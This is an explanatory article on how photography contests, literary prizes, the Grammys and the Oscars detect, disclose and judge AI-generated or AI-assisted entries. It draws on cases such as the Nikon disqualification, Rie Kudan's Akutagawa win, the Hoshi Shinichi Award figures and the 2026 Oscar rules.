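Vague rules still cause trouble. In August 2026, Guy Alston's AI-altered picture of a ram won first place at the Maryland State Fair, in a "Neon Lights" category that allowed entrants to "embellish" their photographs, a word that does not rule out AI. Bensimon (2026), in *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest*, reports that the backlash led to new rules on generative AI.

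Two other contests withdrew first prizes in 2026. In July the arts federation of Hohhot, in northern China, disqualified a picture of three laughing sanitation workers after people online noticed garbled writing on two of the vests. Global Times' *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified* (2026) reports that the federation confirmed the picture was AI-generated, suspended the contest and promised to deal with those responsible. The federation admitted that its checks had been lax. Its statement, which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (*Yangcheng Evening News*) reproduced, did not explain how it had determined that the picture was AI-generated.

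Nikon's Small World in Motion is a contest for video shot through a microscope. The winning entry of 2026 supposedly showed cilia, the tiny hairs that clear the airways, in a child with a rare disease. Robert Hirst, a scientist at Leicester University who has diagnosed the disease for 20 years, said publicly that the movement was wrong and that AI had generated the video. The winner, Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University, maintained that he had used AI only to enhance the images, and Nikon at first agreed that this complied with the rules. *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy* (Khedkar, 2026) reports that Nikon reversed itself on 9 October and disqualified the video for breaking the contest's rules on generative AI. Nikon would not discuss its checks, and said the decision was not a judgment on Xu's intent or professional reputation. Hirst's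 allegation that AI generated the video goes further than anything Nikon announced.

In both contests outsiders raised the alarm after the award. Checking files is a way to find such problems earlier.

### How a contest checks a photograph

World Press Photo has required original camera files from entries in the late rounds since 2014, long before image generators worked well. At the time, it was concerned about retouching. In the 2015 contest, it requested files for 92 entries, and the judges rejected 20 entries at that stage, Amateur Photographer reported. Two photographers sent no files, and their entries did not advance.

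The best evidence is a RAW file, which holds the data from the camera's sensor before software turns it into a picture. According to World Press Photo's *Verification process*, one RAW file per picture is enough. A photographer who has only JPEGs, the ordinary compressed format, must send at least seven frames: the entry, three taken before it and three after. The same applies to phone pictures, which must be emailed straight from the phone. Film photographers send unedited scans and a contact sheet. JPEGs presumably need the extra frames because almost any program can save one, while a convincing RAW file is much harder to fabricate.

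Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?* describes how they load both into Photoshop as layers, resize and align them, and switch between them. Photoshop can also subtract one layer from the other, so identical areas turn black and a missing lamp post, for example, shows up. If the analysts find that someone added, moved or removed an object, the organisers exclude the entry. If they find only heavy changes in colour or tone, the jury decides. Finally, outside researchers check the winners' captions, including who is in the picture and whether the event took place.

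A matching original proves that the entry faithfully reproduces a particular file, but not that the scene was genuine, since a photographer can pose people or photograph a generated picture on a screen. The frames taken just before and after help because they show how people moved and the light shifted, and they may show that a moment was staged. They are weaker evidence now that AI can generate video, and therefore a run of consistent frames.

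A missing original file may or may not be a sign of cheating. Travel Photographer of the Year (TPOTY), another large contest, asks all finalists for RAW files. TPOTY's *Real or fake* calls a failure to send them a red flag but accepts that the photographer may be travelling. World Press Photo avoids having to judge guilt by requiring the file for any award.

Content Credentials, a newer kind of evidence, are signed records of where a file came from, and some cameras can attach one as they take the picture. The camera computes a short code, called a hash, from the image data and signs it with a secret key stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture, the hash no longer matches. Editing programs that support the system add their own signed entries listing the changes they made. Content Credentials are much stronger evidence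 than the ordinary data on time, camera model and exposure that every digital camera writes into its files, because free software can rewrite that data. The Sony awards require entrants to leave the ordinary data in place.

A valid Content Credentials signature shows that a device with that key produced the file and that nobody has altered it without leaving a record. Like a RAW file, it cannot rule out that the camera photographed a screen. A missing signature means very little, because many cameras cannot add one and many websites remove it. World Press Photo's list of acceptable files for 2026 does not mention Content Credentials. They would give a contest that already collects RAW files a useful second check, but requiring them would exclude photographers with older cameras.

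Photography contests can check original files because a camera records the scene before the photographer edits it. A RAW file has more tones and usually a wider view than the cropped entry, so it is hard to reconstruct from the entry. Writing has no equivalent record. A novelist may keep drafts and timestamps, but a person can type out generated sentences at an ordinary speed, and an LLM can produce a rough first draft as easily as a polished final one.

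## Writing prizes that accept AI: the Akutagawa Prize, the Hoshi Shinichi Award and the Prix Pascal

Writing has no equivalent of a camera's original file, so the jury of a writing prize usually learns about AI use only from the writer. Some prizes accept this and admit work made with AI. In the best-known disclosure, which nobody had asked for, the novelist Rie Kudan (spelled Qudan by some publishers) told reporters in January 2024 that ChatGPT had written about a twentieth of the book for which she had just won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most prestigious literary award. She later decided that this figure was much too high.

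### Rie Kudan and the Akutagawa Prize

The Akutagawa Prize goes twice a year to fiction by an emerging author. Kudan, then 33, won with *Tokyo-to Dojo-to*, published in English as *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Nippon.com's interview with her, *Qudan Rie* (2025), describes the setting as an alternative Tokyo that hosted the 2020 Olympics in a stadium designed by Zaha Hadid, which Japan in reality decided not to build because of its cost. The narrator, Sara Machina, is an architect working on a comfortable high-rise prison for a society she finds too tolerant of criminals. In the novel, she talks to a chatbot.

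The Taipei Times (2024) reported that one judge called Kudan's novel "almost flawless" and "universally enjoyable". Kudan said at the press conference that "probably about 5 percent" of the text was "written directly from the generative A.I.", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This award winning Japanese novel was written partly by ChatGPT*. The Japan Times (2025) identified this text as the chatbot's lines in the dialogue.

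Good e-Reader reports that Kudan corrected her estimate that 5 per cent of the book was AI text after rereading it and finding that such text "barely makes up a whole page". She called her earlier comments overblown and said she had altered what she borrowed so that it did not disrupt the flow. Yu gives the book's length as 143 pages, so 5 per cent would be about seven pages, roughly seven times her corrected figure.

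The lower figure is more credible because she gave it after going back to the text, while the first was a guess in front of reporters. But both figures rest on her word alone, and The Japan Times was still printing the higher one in May 2025.

Neither figure covers what ChatGPT contributed to the ideas. Kudan told the broadcaster NHK that the novel "really started with chatGPT" and that she had made full use of it to conceive the story. The book would easily have met a cap on the share of generated text, but a ban on any use of AI would have excluded it even if she had rewritten every line of the chatbot's speech.

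Kudan kept the prize. She had broken no promise, since the Akutagawa organisers choose from published fiction and authors do not fill in an entry form. The novelist Keiichiro Hirano, one of the judges, wrote on X that the jury did not see her use of AI as a problem because generative AI appears in the novel as itself, but he expected other uses to cause problems in future. His distinction is reasonable, because readers of Kudan's book know that the chatbot's words are supposed to come from a machine, even if they do not know that some of them really did.

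*30–70*, by the Russian writer Yana Vagner, won the Valentin Kataev prize for short stories in 2025. According to Yu, the story opens with Vagner's prompt and the reply from Alice, an AI assistant made by the Russian company Yandex. Vagner then used Alice for climate reports that recur in the text.

Japanese award bodies began reconsidering their terms of entry after Kudan's announcement, according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*. A veteran editor told the news agency Kyodo that in practice it was hard to tell whether a writer had used AI, and that some readers might feel cheated. As late as October 2025, the novelist Ran Satomi (2025) wrote that only a tiny number of prizes seemed to permit generative AI. He was writing in *小説部門：講評*, his juror's report on a Kanazawa University prize for young writers. That prize had no rule on AI, and he regarded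 AI-assisted entries as a grey area.

Satomi also admitted that jurors could not catch every form of cheating. He decided to assume good faith when judging, partly because he wanted to keep believing in the pride of young writers. This is a humane way to treat teenagers and students, but it leaves honest entrants unsure whether asking ChatGPT for a plot would count as cheating.

### A decade of machine entries at the Hoshi award

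The business newspaper Nikkei founded the Hoshi Shinichi Award in 2013 in memory of a science fiction writer known for very short stories. Entries should show scientific imagination and run to no more than 10,000 Japanese characters. The rules for the thirteenth round, judged in early 2026, allow "non-humans (artificial intelligence etc.)" to enter if they name a guardian or agent whom the organisers can contact. This playfully worded rule makes a person answerable for every machine-made story.

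The same rules direct people who use generative AI to separate instructions on the award's website. They also limit each person to one story and keep entrants' personal details from the jurors. If a winning story infringes copyright, even by accident, Nikkei may take back the award and remove the story from the e-book of winners. People who use an LLM could infringe by accident, because it can reproduce a passage from its training data that they have never read.

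In March 2016 a team led by Hitoshi Matsubara, a professor at Future University Hakodate, publicly reported on the AI-generated work it had submitted to the Hoshi Shinichi Award. The team was called the Whimsical Artificial Intelligence Project, according to Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission to Nikkei's "Seiichi Hoshi Award"* (2016). This was before LLMs, and people had prepared much of the material that the program assembled. The entry did not win. In Matsubara, Matayoshi and Yoshizaki's *What "Creation" Means in an Era Where AI Writes Novels* (2016), Matsubara discussed it with Naoki Matayoshi, a comedian who had won the Akutagawa Prize the year before. Ten years later Matsubara was one of the six final judges of the Hoshi award.

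An AI-assisted story first won a Hoshi prize in 2022. Its author, Kamome Ashizawa, had used AI to produce 101 stories in three weeks. AI had mostly generated 100 of them, and the winner was the one Ashizawa had mostly written. Five AI-assisted winners are now on record. Yu has collected their uses of AI, which differ widely.

| Year | Story and writer | Prize | What is known about the AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
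| 2022 | *Are You There?*, Kamome Ashizawa | Excellence Award | A little AI in a mostly human-written story |
| 2025 | *The Last Painter*, Toh Katagiri | Excellence Award | Organisers classed it as AI-assisted without saying how |
| 2026 | *Genome Tower*, Shamizui | Grand Prix | Apparently only the name of a fictional disease |
| 2026 | *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, En Shijima | Excellence Award | Shijima said the work felt more like "choosing" than "writing" |
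| 2026 | *Erinnerung*, Rino Takinouchi | Excellence Award | ChatGPT produced initial material, which Takinouchi rewrote extensively |

*Genome Tower*, which won its author a million yen, is written as electronic letters from a virus researcher to a former teacher. The researcher has finally made a drug that wipes out every virus and given it to his sick wife, with results he did not expect. Much of the story's interest comes from its biology, such as genes that copy themselves around the genome and parasites that control their hosts, and an invented disease name is a very small part of that.

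*The Last Painter* is harder to classify. A fellow finalist says Katagiri told the group that every sentence was Katagiri's own. This second-hand account is compatible with the organisers' label, since Katagiri may have used AI for ideas or research. Shijima's remark about choosing suggests a method closer to David Jhave Johnston's carving of machine output in *ReRites*, although Shijima has not published a comparable record of the work.

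For the 2026 round, Nikkei's *日経「星新一賞」グランプリに しゃみずい 氏* (2026) reports 2,107 entries, 491 of which Nikkei recognised as partly created by AI. The previous year's figure was 93 of 1,657, so the share rose from under 6 per cent to 23 per cent in one year. Entries without recognised AI use grew by only 52, from 1,564 to 1,616, so stories made with AI account for nearly nine-tenths of the growth in entries. Because each entrant may submit only one story, the AI entries came from hundreds of different people rather than from a few submitting many stories each, as Ashizawa did.

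Three of the four winners in the general (adult) division had used AI. If AI users and everyone else had been equally likely to win, the chance of at least three such winners out of four would be about 4 per cent. This may not mean that AI gave them an advantage. The calculation uses figures for the whole contest, including a junior division where AI use may be rarer, so the share of AI users among adult entrants was probably higher and the result less surprising. One of the three winners was *Genome Tower*, and it is hard to believe that it won because of a disease name. People who experiment with AI may also be more committed entrants.

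### AlphaPolis cancels a winner's book

The Japanese publisher AlphaPolis runs contests for web novels, which writers publish online in instalments. In 2025 it dropped the print edition and manga of a winner that was largely AI-generated. The novel, which had won the publisher's eighteenth fantasy award and the readers' prize, is about an overworked office worker who lands in another world and finds that her modest skill at tidying up is the strongest power there.

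Automaton's *AI-generated isekai novel that won a literary contest Grand Prize* reports that the publisher's new guidelines ban AI-generated works. The case is awkward for the publisher because the public liked the book enough to give it the readers' prize. Readers in some experiments have also preferred machine-written texts to human ones.

The author lost the main benefits of winning because of a rule that AlphaPolis adopted after the contest, which is hard on someone who had broken no earlier ban. But a publisher has to be able to sell the books it prints, and it may not be able to stop others from copying a text that no person wrote. AlphaPolis could have avoided most of the trouble by asking about AI before the vote, and readers could then have taken the answer into account.

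The new rule will be easiest to apply to books like the one that prompted it, while a heavily rewritten story such as *Erinnerung* would be harder to classify.

### The Prix Pascal and its critics

On 21 October 2026, the French technology entrepreneurs Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentre announced the Prix Pascal, which requires writers to use AI. They called it the first literary prize for books written with artificial intelligence, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). At the time, people in French publishing were arguing over a novel that the Goncourt jury had dropped after allegations of AI use.

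The claim to be first is doubtful. A Japanese prize for short pieces and poems written with the story-writing program AI Noberisuto dates from 2022, according to the conference abstract *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing* (2026). The founders may have created the first such prize for whole books.

Its namesake is Blaise Pascal, who invented a calculating machine in 1642, when he was 19, and later wrote the *Pensées*. Anyone may enter, from any country, with a manuscript in French and no publisher. On its website, the Prix Pascal (2026) asks for three items at the same time:

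- The "seed" is the pitch from which the book grew, of about 4,000 characters. It can take any form, including a poem or a dialogue. The organisers publish the winner's seed if the author agrees.
- The manuscript runs to about 300,000 characters, or some 50,000 words. Entrants submit it anonymously. It may already have appeared through a self-publishing service, but not with a traditional publisher.
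- The technical file names the LLM and gives the agents (AI programs that carry out several steps on their own) or the prompt. The organisers treat the choice of tool as information for the jury and not as a reason to reject anybody.

The founders of the Prix Pascal write in its manifesto that the prize rewards conception, meaning the form the author chose, the limits the author set and the order the author imposed on the material. It does not reward a machine's ability to produce a text, which they say is no longer news. They argue that what machines can carry out changes every year, but the author remains responsible for his or her decisions. The book must also address an ecological, social or ethical problem.

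The Prix Pascal rewards the idea and leaves the writing to AI, which is almost the reverse of the US Copyright Office's test. The founders note that French law has not yet settled who owns works written with AI, so the winner could receive a publishing contract for a book they may not fully own.

Katie Dancey-Downs (2026), in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, calls the prize "a dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels. She thinks it could reward someone for putting a prompt into ChatGPT. This is a little unfair to the founders, whose criteria would count against a book that took so little thought. But a jury may not be able to tell how much thought a book took, since a fluent novel with an interesting starting idea might owe very little to its author's decisions.

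Her other objection is that AI companies trained their models on books without the authors' consent. The manifesto doesn't answer this, and openness by entrants wouldn't resolve it, because the complaint is against the companies that made the tools. Dancey-Downs reports that in mid-October the Society of Authors, a British writers' body, helped to launch a charter under which publishers and prize organisers could pledge to use generative AI openly and responsibly. The Society withdrew about a week later after its members protested.

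Some writers are less worried about AI copying their work. Kudan told The Guardian, in an interview archived by News Sniffer as *Author Rie Qudan*, that even if AI copied hers, some part of her would remain that nobody could copy. That is perhaps easier for her to say as an established prize-winner, since a beginner competing with thousands of generated manuscripts has more to lose.

The founders' best argument is that AI can help people who are excluded because they struggle to write. Fluent writing depends on schooling, free time and the language spoken at home, and a disorder such as dyslexia can keep someone with a good story from ever writing it down. AI can give these people some of the help that people with money get from an editor or a ghostwriter. But this argument supports admitting them to ordinary prizes at least as strongly as it supports a separate prize, where every winner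 is labelled as having used AI.

The organisation of the first edition looked hurried. At the launch the prize had no jury and no declared prize money. The founders told AFP that it was for fiction, but the website particularly encourages non-fiction. Manuscripts were due at the end of November, when the ten finalists were also to be selected. At 250 words a minute, one juror would need more than 300 hours to read a hundred manuscripts, so the five jurors would have had to divide up the books or rely heavily on the two-page seeds. The founders planned to name the winner in December.

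The criteria also conflict. According to the website, the jury will judge only the quality of the work, but under the manifesto it also looks for new methods, described well enough for another author to reuse them. Jurors cannot see the method by reading the novel and have to rely on the technical file, so an entrant who describes an ingenious process well gains an advantage whether or not the description is accurate.

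### What organisers can learn by asking

Nikkei keeps count of AI use among its entrants, so it knows that use rose fivefold in a year. Organisers who don't ask about AI, or who ban it and receive only denials, don't have this information. The Hoshi figures also give other organisers an early indication of what an open contest may soon receive.

A yes-or-no answer is a poor description of how AI was used in an individual book, however, and a percentage would not be much better. Kudan had no reason to exaggerate, yet her figure was wrong by a factor of seven and left out the help with ideas. It would be more useful to ask which tasks the writer gave to AI, which passages contain its words, and whether the writer has kept the conversations.

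The founders of the Prix Pascal hope that a yearly prize with fixed criteria will measure the state of AI writing and how much of it is the machine's work. The prize would cover only people who chose to enter an AI competition, and it would rely on their entry forms for how much the AI contributed. Comparing the winning books over several years would still be useful, provided the jury's tastes do not change along with the models.

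Hoshi entrants who admit to using AI remain eligible, so they have less reason to hide it than entrants to a prize that bans AI. The count of 491 is therefore probably closer to the real number than a similar count at such a prize would be. Some entrants may still keep quiet for fear that jurors or readers will think less of them.

The fantasy writer Mark Lawrence ran a book cover contest as part of his Self-Published Fantasy Blog-Off. The entry form asked authors whether AI had made any part of the cover, and any answer except "no" disqualified it. The author of the 2023 winner answered "no", but artists on Twitter quickly identified the picture as AI-generated. File 770's *SPFBO cover contest killed* reports that they were right and that Lawrence ended the contest. The author had not made the cover, so the answer may have been sincere. Publishers who enter books on behalf of novelists also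 describe work they did not make.

At the Prix Pascal, by contrast, someone with an unpublished novel might be tempted to claim falsely that an LLM had helped to write it in order to qualify. Dancey-Downs expects the prompts to prove that a machine did the writing, but running them again would not reproduce the book.

Dated, saved conversations with an AI program are better evidence than a form filled in afterwards. They can show which sentences the program supplied and what the writer did with them, and an organiser can compare them with the finished book. They are much less useful for proving that a writer did not use AI, because the writer can withhold some conversations or use an undisclosed second account.

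## The Grammys and the Oscars: judging the human share of a collective work

The Grammys and the Oscars both admit work made with AI and apply a human-contribution test. Before they can decide whether the human part is large enough, they have to settle whose work a category honours. A jury with doubts about a novel usually has one person to ask, but a film credits hundreds of people and a pop song often a dozen. The best-known prizes in both industries mostly go to particular people for particular jobs, such as writing, singing or editing.

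Under the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' rulebook for the 2026 Oscars, *98th Academy Awards of Merit* (2025), most awards go to "designated individuals". Actors choose the acting nominees, writers choose the writing nominees, and the whole membership then votes on the winners. The Grammys also divide credit for a single recording. Record of the Year goes to the performers, producers and engineers, while Song of the Year goes only to the songwriters.

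Dividing credit for collective work was difficult before AI. In late November 2026 the film academy ruled the score of Tony Gilroy's film *Behemoth!* ineligible. Gilroy had hired nine composers, including Michael Giacchino and Alan Silvestri, and credited them as a collective. AI played no part in the dispute, and everybody knew who had written the music. Inquisitr's *Tony Gilroy calls Academy ruling on his 9-composer score 'a frightened decision'* (2026) reports that the academy did not say which provision the score had failed to meet. A song by one of the nine, Lukas Frank, remains eligible.

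### The Grammy rule and "Heart on My Sleeve"

In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew millions of plays before streaming services removed it after a complaint from Universal Music Group, which releases both artists' records. The trustees of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, agreed on a rule about AI in May and published it in June, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Only 'human creators' eligible to win Grammys in response to AI*.

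MyJoyOnline printed the rule, which works as follows:

- Only human creators can enter, receive a nomination or win, and a work with no human authorship is ineligible in every category.
- A work that contains AI-generated material is eligible if the human part is "meaningful and more than de minimis", a legal phrase for something too minor to matter.
- The human part must be relevant to the category. In a songwriting category, people must have written a meaningful part of the music or lyrics, and in a performance category they must have performed a meaningful part.
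- Whoever made the AI-generated material cannot receive an award for that portion.

Harvey Mason Jr., the Recording Academy's chief executive, said the academy would not honour "someone who just prompted AI". Rolling Stone India also quotes him telling the Associated Press that music with AI-created elements was "absolutely eligible" but that the AI portion would not win anything.

Requiring the human contribution to be relevant to the award category makes the rule more precise than a general demand for human involvement. For example, Telisha Jones writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, a synthetic singer who reached the Billboard charts in 2025, and the music generator Suno produces the singing and accompaniment. Under the wording of the rule, Jones could enter a songwriting category, but nobody could enter Monet's singing for a vocal award.

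Ghostwriter's team entered "Heart on My Sleeve" for two songwriting awards in September 2023. Mason first said the song was eligible on the creative side because a human had written it. Days later he explained that it could not compete, because neither the artists nor their label had cleared the voices and the song was not commercially available.

The Recording Academy has never put a number on "meaningful", but the same set of changes did include one for human contributors to an album. According to American Songwriter's *The Recording Academy Details Grammy Awards Criteria for AI-Generated Music*, songwriters, producers, engineers and featured artists must have contributed to at least 20 per cent of an album to share in Album of the Year. The academy can apply that threshold because it counts playing time. No comparable unit exists for measuring how much of a melody came from a person who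 generated fifty versions, kept one and rewrote the chorus.

TechRepublic's *Grammys’ New AI Guidelines Seek Authenticity But Uncertainty Remains* (2026) argues that the guidelines have raised more questions than they answered. That criticism is fair, since entrants have to guess where the limit lies, but setting a percentage would only appear to answer the question, as Rie Kudan's mistaken estimate for her novel showed. In June 2026 the Recording Academy announced changes for the next Grammys, including five new categories and a looser limit on entries for best new artist. Sherman (2026), in *The Grammys add 5 new categories*, lists no change to the AI rule.

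### What "Now and Then" got through the rule

John Lennon recorded a demo of "Now and Then" at home in New York in the late 1970s, singing at the piano into a cassette recorder. Yoko Ono gave the tape to Paul McCartney in 1994, and the three surviving Beatles tried to build a record around it the following year. The piano kept drowning out the voice and the tape hummed, so they gave up.

The director Peter Jackson's team later developed software for his documentary *The Beatles: Get Back* that could separate sounds recorded together on one track. Once the software had isolated Lennon's voice, McCartney and Ringo Starr recorded new parts and added guitar that George Harrison had played in 1995. The song came out in November 2023 and won the Grammy for Best Rock Performance in February 2025.

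Separation programs usually learn from recordings available as both a finished mix and individual tracks. The software cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. A neural network then estimates what share of that strength comes from the voice. If a frequency has a strength of 10 and the estimated share is 70 per cent, the program keeps 7. Doing this for every frequency in every slice leaves a track that contains mostly voice.

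McCartney's first remarks about using AI, in June 2023, led many people to expect an imitation of Lennon. Mason thought at about the same time that the record would probably qualify, Happy Mag reported. The facts that emerged later made it an easy case. Lennon had sung every word, and the other three had played their parts. The program had to estimate the voice where it overlapped with the piano, so the recovered voice is not a perfect copy. But the notes, words and phrasing all came from the musicians, and the award was for a performance.

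The win therefore shows little about the limits of the rule. If the Beatles had used a model of Lennon's voice to sing a missing verse, Lennon would not have performed that verse. But the playing by McCartney, Starr and Harrison would presumably still have been more than de minimis, and the record could have competed in the same category. A band with a wholly synthetic lead singer might qualify in the same way. Mason's assurance that the AI portion wins nothing would be hard to apply in such cases, because voters hear one recording and the Grammy goes to its performers.

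### Adrien Brody's Hungarian

In *The Brutalist* (2024), Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones play a Hungarian architect and his wife, and both speak some of their lines in Hungarian. In January 2025 the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, told the trade site RedShark News that the production had used Respeecher, a program that changes the sound of recorded speech, to correct their pronunciation. RedShark News wrote in *The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences clarifies the use of AI* that it had been caught up in an Oscars row "rather unwittingly".

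This type of software converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Jancsó, a native speaker, said the team first asked the actors to re-record the difficult sounds and then tried other actors, but neither worked. He recorded some of the speech himself, and the software converted it into the actors' voices. He said the changes mostly involved replacing individual letters.

The director, Brady Corbet, answered that the performances were entirely Brody's and Jones's own. He said the team had refined certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian dialogue and changed none of the English. Jancsó had also mentioned generative AI in connection with architectural images near the end of the film. Corbet replied that artists had drawn the buildings by hand, and that some background pictures in one video deliberately imitated crude computer renderings from around 1980.

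Brody won Best Actor in March. The interview had appeared weeks before the final vote, so film academy members could have considered it, though nobody knows how many did or how much it mattered to them. Much of his part is in English, so the few corrected vowels were a small fraction of the performance the award honoured.

Some of what audiences heard as Brody, however, began as a recording of Jancsó. Films have long combined performers in this way. Marni Nixon sang most of Audrey Hepburn's songs in *My Fair Lady* without credit. Respeecher makes the second person much harder to detect, because the borrowed sounds come out in the star's own voice. It also helped Karla Sofía Gascón reach notes outside her range in *Emilia Pérez*, for which she was nominated for Best Actress that same year.

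### The Oscar rules of 2025 and 2026

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences published its first rule on generative AI seven weeks after Brody's win, on the advice of its Science and Technology Council. Under the rule, in *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025), a film's use of generative AI or other software should "neither help nor harm" its prospects of being nominated. Voters should weigh how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship".

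These two instructions conflict when a tool does work that a person would otherwise have done, because the human share shrinks and a voter who follows the second instruction will mark the film down. They are compatible only for uses like Jancsó's, where the tool leaves the main creative decisions with people. The academy also did not require studios to disclose their use of AI, so voters had to weigh AI use that many of them would know nothing about. OPB's *Oscar voters actually need to watch the nominated movies now* (2025) placed the new text in the context of the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023, in which AI had been a major issue.

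A year later the academy turned part of this advice into conditions of entry. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), dated 1 May, applies to films released in 2026 and to the ceremony of March 2027. It contains three provisions on AI:

- In the acting categories, a role must appear in the film's legal billing and be "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent".
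- In the writing categories, screenplays "must be human-authored".
- For any film, the academy may ask how the makers used generative AI and how much of the work people wrote or made themselves.

Creative Bloq's *Does the Oscars' AI ban really mean anything?* (2026) reports that the sentence about tools that neither help nor harm is still in the rulebook. The film academy therefore now decides eligibility before the vote for actors and writers, but for the other crafts it mostly leaves voters to judge the human share of the work.

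The acting rule excludes performers such as Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character that its maker, Particle6, had promoted as an actress. Two months earlier, Norwood's Instagram account had posted about looking forward to going to the Oscars. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) reports that the academy compared AI to sound, colour and computer-generated imagery, which its rules had come to accommodate. The comparison works for visual effects but is less convincing for acting, because none of those technologies was presented as a replacement for the person who would receive the award.

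### A generated film and the meaning of animation

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science fiction feature in four stories by Zack London, who publishes videos on YouTube as Gossip Goblin. Its producer, Fable Studio, planned billboards and voter screenings to support a bid for Best Animated Feature. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) describes it as the first fully AI-generated feature to get a general US cinema release and the first AI film to get an American age rating, an R.

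The film is not among the 38 in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). The animation branch had rejected it, according to an IndieWire report summarised in Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026). The branch relied on a definition of an animated film as one that gives characters or objects the illusion of life through movement created for them "by any human means". Fable intends to appeal and continue its campaign. El Khyat's *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (2026) also reports the planned appeal.

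London says the voices and music are human, according to 24 Orë's *Filmi i parë i krijuar tërësisht me inteligjencë artificiale mbërrin në kinema* (2026). If so, the film contains a good deal of human work and would do well under a test that added up all the contributions. But the award is for animation, and its definition depends on who made the figures move, so most of that work is irrelevant. The branch seems to have applied the Grammy rule's reasoning about a songwriter or a singer to a whole film.

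The film academy drew a comparable line in 2010, when it added to its rules that motion capture, which records an actor's movements and transfers them to a digital figure, is not by itself an animation technique. The rule excluded movement that a person had performed but no animator had made. London's film raises the opposite difficulty, since he can say that he directed the movement through his prompts and his choice of results. Fable could argue that a prompt is a "human means", as a pencil is. The branch would probably reply much as the US Copyright Office did to Jason Allen, that asking for a result differs from making it, although the academy is free to define animation as it likes.

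Such films also have their own prizes. In January 2026, the 1 Billion Followers Summit in Dubai gave its $1 million AI Film Award to the Tunisian director Zoubeir Jlassi for *Lily*. Entrants had to make at least 70 per cent of their film with Google's AI tools.

### A cloned voice, a generated background and a drafted script

The two sets of rules give different answers depending on what AI contributed and which award is at stake.

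Software can produce a cloned voice either from typed text or by converting another person's singing or speech. Typed text involves no human performance, so neither academy could honour the voice. Conversion starts from a real performance, and under the Grammy rule the person who sang or spoke may have a claim to a performance award if the recording is lawful and on sale. The person whose voice was cloned has no such claim, because they did not perform.

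The Oscars require that a human perform the role and have agreed to do so. Brody would almost certainly still qualify, and the studio could prove it with the original sound recordings. A harder case is *As Deep as the Grave*, an independent film that uses AI to show Val Kilmer after his death. PetaPixel's *The Oscar Must Go to a Human for Performances and Writing* (2026) reports that the film academy did not comment on whether he would be eligible and said it would review such films case by case. A family can give permission to use an actor's likeness, but if Kilmer did not act the scenes, the rule's wording appears to exclude him. If another actor performed them beneath Kilmer's digital face, that actor might have the better claim, as long as the film's billing credits the role to that actor.

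Generated scenery does not affect the actors' or writers' eligibility. It matters for production design, cinematography and visual effects, where the film academy does not ban it and voters weigh the human contribution. From this season, every member who votes in the final round for visual effects must watch three-minute reels that show shots before and after the effects work, a change that Cartoon Brew also reports. A reel can show that a city skyline replaced a green screen, but unless the makers explain their method, it does not show whether an artist spent weeks modelling the skyline or a generator produced it in a minute.

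The nearest musical equivalent is a human singer over an AI-generated backing track. The singer could still compete for a vocal award, and the lyricist for a songwriting award. A production award would be much harder to justify, because the backing track is a large part of what a producer makes.

Suppose an LLM drafts a script, and a screenwriter then changes the ending, cuts two characters and rewrites most of the dialogue. The Recording Academy would ask whether the writer's part was meaningful, and it clearly was. The film academy's rule is harder to interpret, because "human-authored" could mean that a person wrote enough to count as the author or that a person wrote all of it. The 2026 announcement gives no threshold and does not mention research, outlines or translation.

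The rulebook also requires a screenwriting credit in the film's billing, but a credit is poor evidence of human authorship. Under the agreement that ended the 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America and the studios do not count AI output as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. A writer hired to revise a generated draft can therefore receive the same credit as the author of an original script. This sensibly protects writers' pay and standing, but the credits therefore do not show whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft.

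### Can voters measure a human share?

Critics objected to the Oscar rules as soon as they appeared. Creative Bloq quotes one who called them "performative signalling" and unenforceable, since nobody can tell for certain whether a writer used AI. Others thought the rules excluded only films and performers that had no chance of winning. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) points out that the film academy has accepted the spread of generative AI and left voters to judge whether people drove a film's creative direction.

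The film academy's president, Lynette Howell Taylor, told the Associated Press that human authorship would always be central to eligibility, and its chief executive, Bill Kramer, said the academy would reassess the matter every year. In October 2026 Howell Taylor told Variety that films must come from a human-driven workflow, and that the academy's AI rules would have to address copyright, transparency and disclosure. *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* (Rottenberg) presents the academy's right to request information as part of a clearer boundary around authorship.

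That right is more useful than its critics allow. A film production leaves contracts, drafts, sound recordings and invoices, and many people know what happened. A studio that lied about a screenplay would need all of them to keep quiet, while a novelist working alone would not depend on anyone else. The rule could therefore deter false claims even if the academy seldom uses it.

It helps voters much less. The academy has promised to ask questions where it sees fit, but it has not promised to pass the answers on to its more than 11,000 members, and studios have no general duty to volunteer them. A cinematographer on the nominating committee may recognise a generated background from long experience, but most final-round voters have worked in other crafts and will see only the finished film.

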